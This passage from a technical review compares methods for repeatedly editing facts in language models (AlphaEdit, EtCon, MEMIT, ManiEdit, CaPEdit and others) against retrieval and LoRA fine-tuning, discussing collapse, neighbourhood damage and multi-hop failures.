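| zsRE | 2.8 / 2.4 / 38.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.0 | 18.7 / 14.0 / 6.3 | 73.5 / 63.1 / 30.2 |
| CounterFact | 0.6 / 0.8 / 31.8 | 0.3 / 0.7 / 0.4 | 61.0 / 43.8 / 16.1 | 67.1 / 53.4 / 24.2 |
| QAEdit | 12.7 / 12.5 / 44.3 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.0 | 18.2 / 14.9 / 7.5 | 70.7 / 62.7 / 33.6 |

AlphaEdit protects the model better than MEMIT does, but the edited model still lost most of its correct answers to unrelated zsRE and QAEdit questions within 1,000 edits. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's edit success was 15.9% on zsRE and zero on the other two datasets. The strict scoring and the test setup both contributed to these low numbers. Li and colleagues used default settings and edited one fact per update, while AlphaEdit's original tests used batches of 100.

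EtCon first fine-tunes a few MLP matrices on each fact, limiting how far each token's probability can move. It then "consolidates" the edits with reinforcement learning, sampling several complete answers to each edited question and making the better ones more likely. Adding only this second stage to AlphaEdit raised its edit success on zsRE from 18.7% to 50.4% and its paraphrase score from 14.0% to 38.7%. On the unedited model, the same training raised edit success only from 2.8% to 5.2%.

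Li and colleagues conclude that the edits had stored facts that the model failed to use. That is reasonable, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes. The result shows that editing made the right answers likely enough for further training to strengthen them, but the facts may not have been stored reliably.

Consolidation didn't repair a model that had already collapsed. After AlphaEdit failed on QAEdit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored zero both before and after consolidation, and its score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, stayed at 23.0%, down from 79.5% before editing. Its score on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 50.1%, but about half of that benchmark's questions have no answer, so a model that never answers gets about half of them right. An average over several benchmarks can hide this kind of failure.

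Li and colleagues did not test ENCORE, anchoring or REVIVE, so there is no comparable measure of how well those methods work when a model generates free-form text.

### What stays poor without a collapse

Preventing collapse does not stop edits from spreading to similar facts. Llama-3-8B's neighbourhood score fell from about 90 before editing to about 60 after editing with either anchored AlphaEdit or ENCORE. The model therefore ranked the wrong object higher on about 40% of prompts about similar subjects, up from about 10%.

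Much of this loss can come early. In the AlphaEdit replication, Llama-3-8B's neighbourhood score had dropped from 89.5 to 69.0 after 2,000 edits, while edit success was still above 99%. Qwen2.5-3B lost only four points over the same number of edits, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model. Stronger protection tends to worsen other results. NSE, for example, protected similar facts well but often failed on reworded prompts.

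Edited models also do poorly on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts. On MQuAKE, accuracy fell almost to zero with plain AlphaEdit, and anchoring prevented this. But accuracy was only about 17% from the beginning, so accumulated damage can't be the main cause of the low scores.

A likely reason edited facts fail to carry over to multi-step questions is where the edit takes effect. Suppose an editor has changed Malaysia's capital to Singapore, and the question is "What is the capital of the country where Petronas has its headquarters?" The question doesn't contain the word "Malaysia", so that word can't produce the edited key. The model has to work out the country internally, and if it does so only after the edited layers, the new fact doesn't affect the answer. Limiting the size of Δ doesn't fix this.

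Writing out the reasoning could help, since "Malaysia" would then appear in the model's own text. Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, but with AlphaEdit the model correctly recalled only 20.4% of the edited facts when asked directly. It correctly answered 13.9% of two-hop, 11.3% of three-hop and 9.5% of four-hop questions. MEMIT scored at most 1.3% on any of them. With EtCon, the model recalled 54.1% of the edited facts and correctly answered 24.2% of two-hop, 14.6% of three-hop and 33.3% of four-hop questions.

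### Retrieval and continued fine-tuning

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared weight editing with two common alternatives for keeping a model up to date. They used WikiBigEdit, a dataset of 506,035 questions in eight groups, which they built by comparing successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024. They averaged the main results over five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

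The first alternative was retrieval. The system stored every updated question with its answer, looked up the two stored questions most similar to a new one, and added them to the prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the updated questions, as expected when the exact question is stored, but it was 78.6% on rewordings and 66.2% on versions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. By the end, running the model took up to twice as long.

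Retrieval barely improved multi-hop answers. One reason, which also limits editing, is that the question doesn't name the middle subject, so the system found both necessary facts only 10% of the time. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models often failed to combine them.

The second alternative was continued fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds no overhead when the model runs. It worked well for about the first 100,000 facts, but then its accuracy fell to the unedited model's level or below. Averaging each newly trained adapter with the previous one, using a weight of 0.25, slowed the early gains but kept the method working through the whole stream.

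The editing methods did much worse. On Llama-2-7B, ROME, its corrected version and MEMIT all collapsed within a few hundred updates, and WISE had returned to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000. Thede and colleagues concluded that current editing methods seemed unsuitable for long sequences of edits at this scale.

That was fair for the methods they tested, none of which were regularised. Later results have weakened the conclusion. On the same dataset, models edited with anchored AlphaEdit and StableEdit still answered correctly on most of the new facts after much longer streams of edits. But those experiments did not compare editing with retrieval or merged adapters, so they don't show that editing is now the better choice. If slower answers are acceptable, retrieval remains the obvious baseline.

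The more recent *EngramEdit* (2026) puts new facts in a separate part of the model, a conditional memory where each input activates only certain entries. It changes the embeddings in this memory and penalises large changes to entries that unrelated inputs are likely to activate. This penalty applies the logic of MEMIT's preservation term to a memory instead of a weight matrix. In tests of up to 5,000 facts in batches of 100, the edited facts stayed accessible and unrelated knowledge was largely intact.

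### Are fixed penalties the wrong approach?

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CaPEdit*, argue that what they call static parameter regularisation restricts the learning of new knowledge and still fails to stop the cumulative loss of ability. They attribute the loss to a mismatch in timescales. One quick edit can change a fact, but the procedural knowledge that guides how a model carries out tasks develops slowly, and rapid edits can't update it reliably.

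Their method builds up a signal for this procedural knowledge over successive edits and uses it, together with the new facts, to guide each update. They report that it improves the preservation of abilities by 49.78% and takes 18.07% of the editing time of most existing methods. The first figure is hard to interpret without a starting point, because going from 20% to 30% of the original ability would be a 50% improvement, and so would going from 60% to 90%. A better result from a different method wouldn't show that fixed penalties caused the earlier losses.

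Other experiments support parts of the objection. In the GEDIT experiments, setting a fixed preservation weight too high sharply reduced edit success, so a penalty can block new facts. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits with ENCORE without noticeable loss of general ability, but ENCORE's edit scores collapsed in a much longer stream of single edits.

Both problems can be avoided, however. Anchoring uses one fixed length but hardly weakens individual edits. Batch-equivalent MEMIT keeps its preservation weight fixed and avoids collapse by accounting for all earlier facts. The best reply to Wu and colleagues is therefore that a penalty can stay fixed throughout the stream if the objective covers everything written so far. LyapLock takes an intermediate approach, with an adjustable preservation weight.

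*CrispEdit* is another counterexample. It restricts updates by projection and keeps the average loss of ability below 1% across its datasets, but that average shows little about how the loss builds up over a long stream of edits.

*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a hard projection like AlphaEdit's removes so many directions that too little room is left for new edits. In tests on long passages of text instead of single facts, every competing method collapsed within 100 to 200 edits. After 500 edits, models edited with ManiEdit were within 1% to 2% of their original scores on most general tasks.

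ManiEdit protects pretrained knowledge with an "energy-weighted penalty", ‖ΔΣ^(1/2)‖². This is exactly MEMIT's preservation term, because Σ is the same matrix as C. ManiEdit uses a projection only for earlier edits. Each new key can remove one more direction from the remaining space, so the room for new edits still shrinks, though more slowly at the start.

### Which models researchers have tested

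Experiments with these constraints have mostly used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, such as Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. In the original MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues edited the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but they used plain MEMIT in a single batch, so their results provide no evidence about regularised sequential editing.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning have received less attention. Li and colleagues tried EtCon on one of them, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Edit success on zsRE was 88.6%, but the score on unrelated questions was only 17.0%.

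A model's size doesn't reliably predict how many edits it can tolerate. AlphaEdit worked on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the replication, and failed on Gemma-2-2B, which has twice as many parameters but normalises the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. Larger models might still tolerate more edits, because their wider matrices have more directions in which to store new facts.
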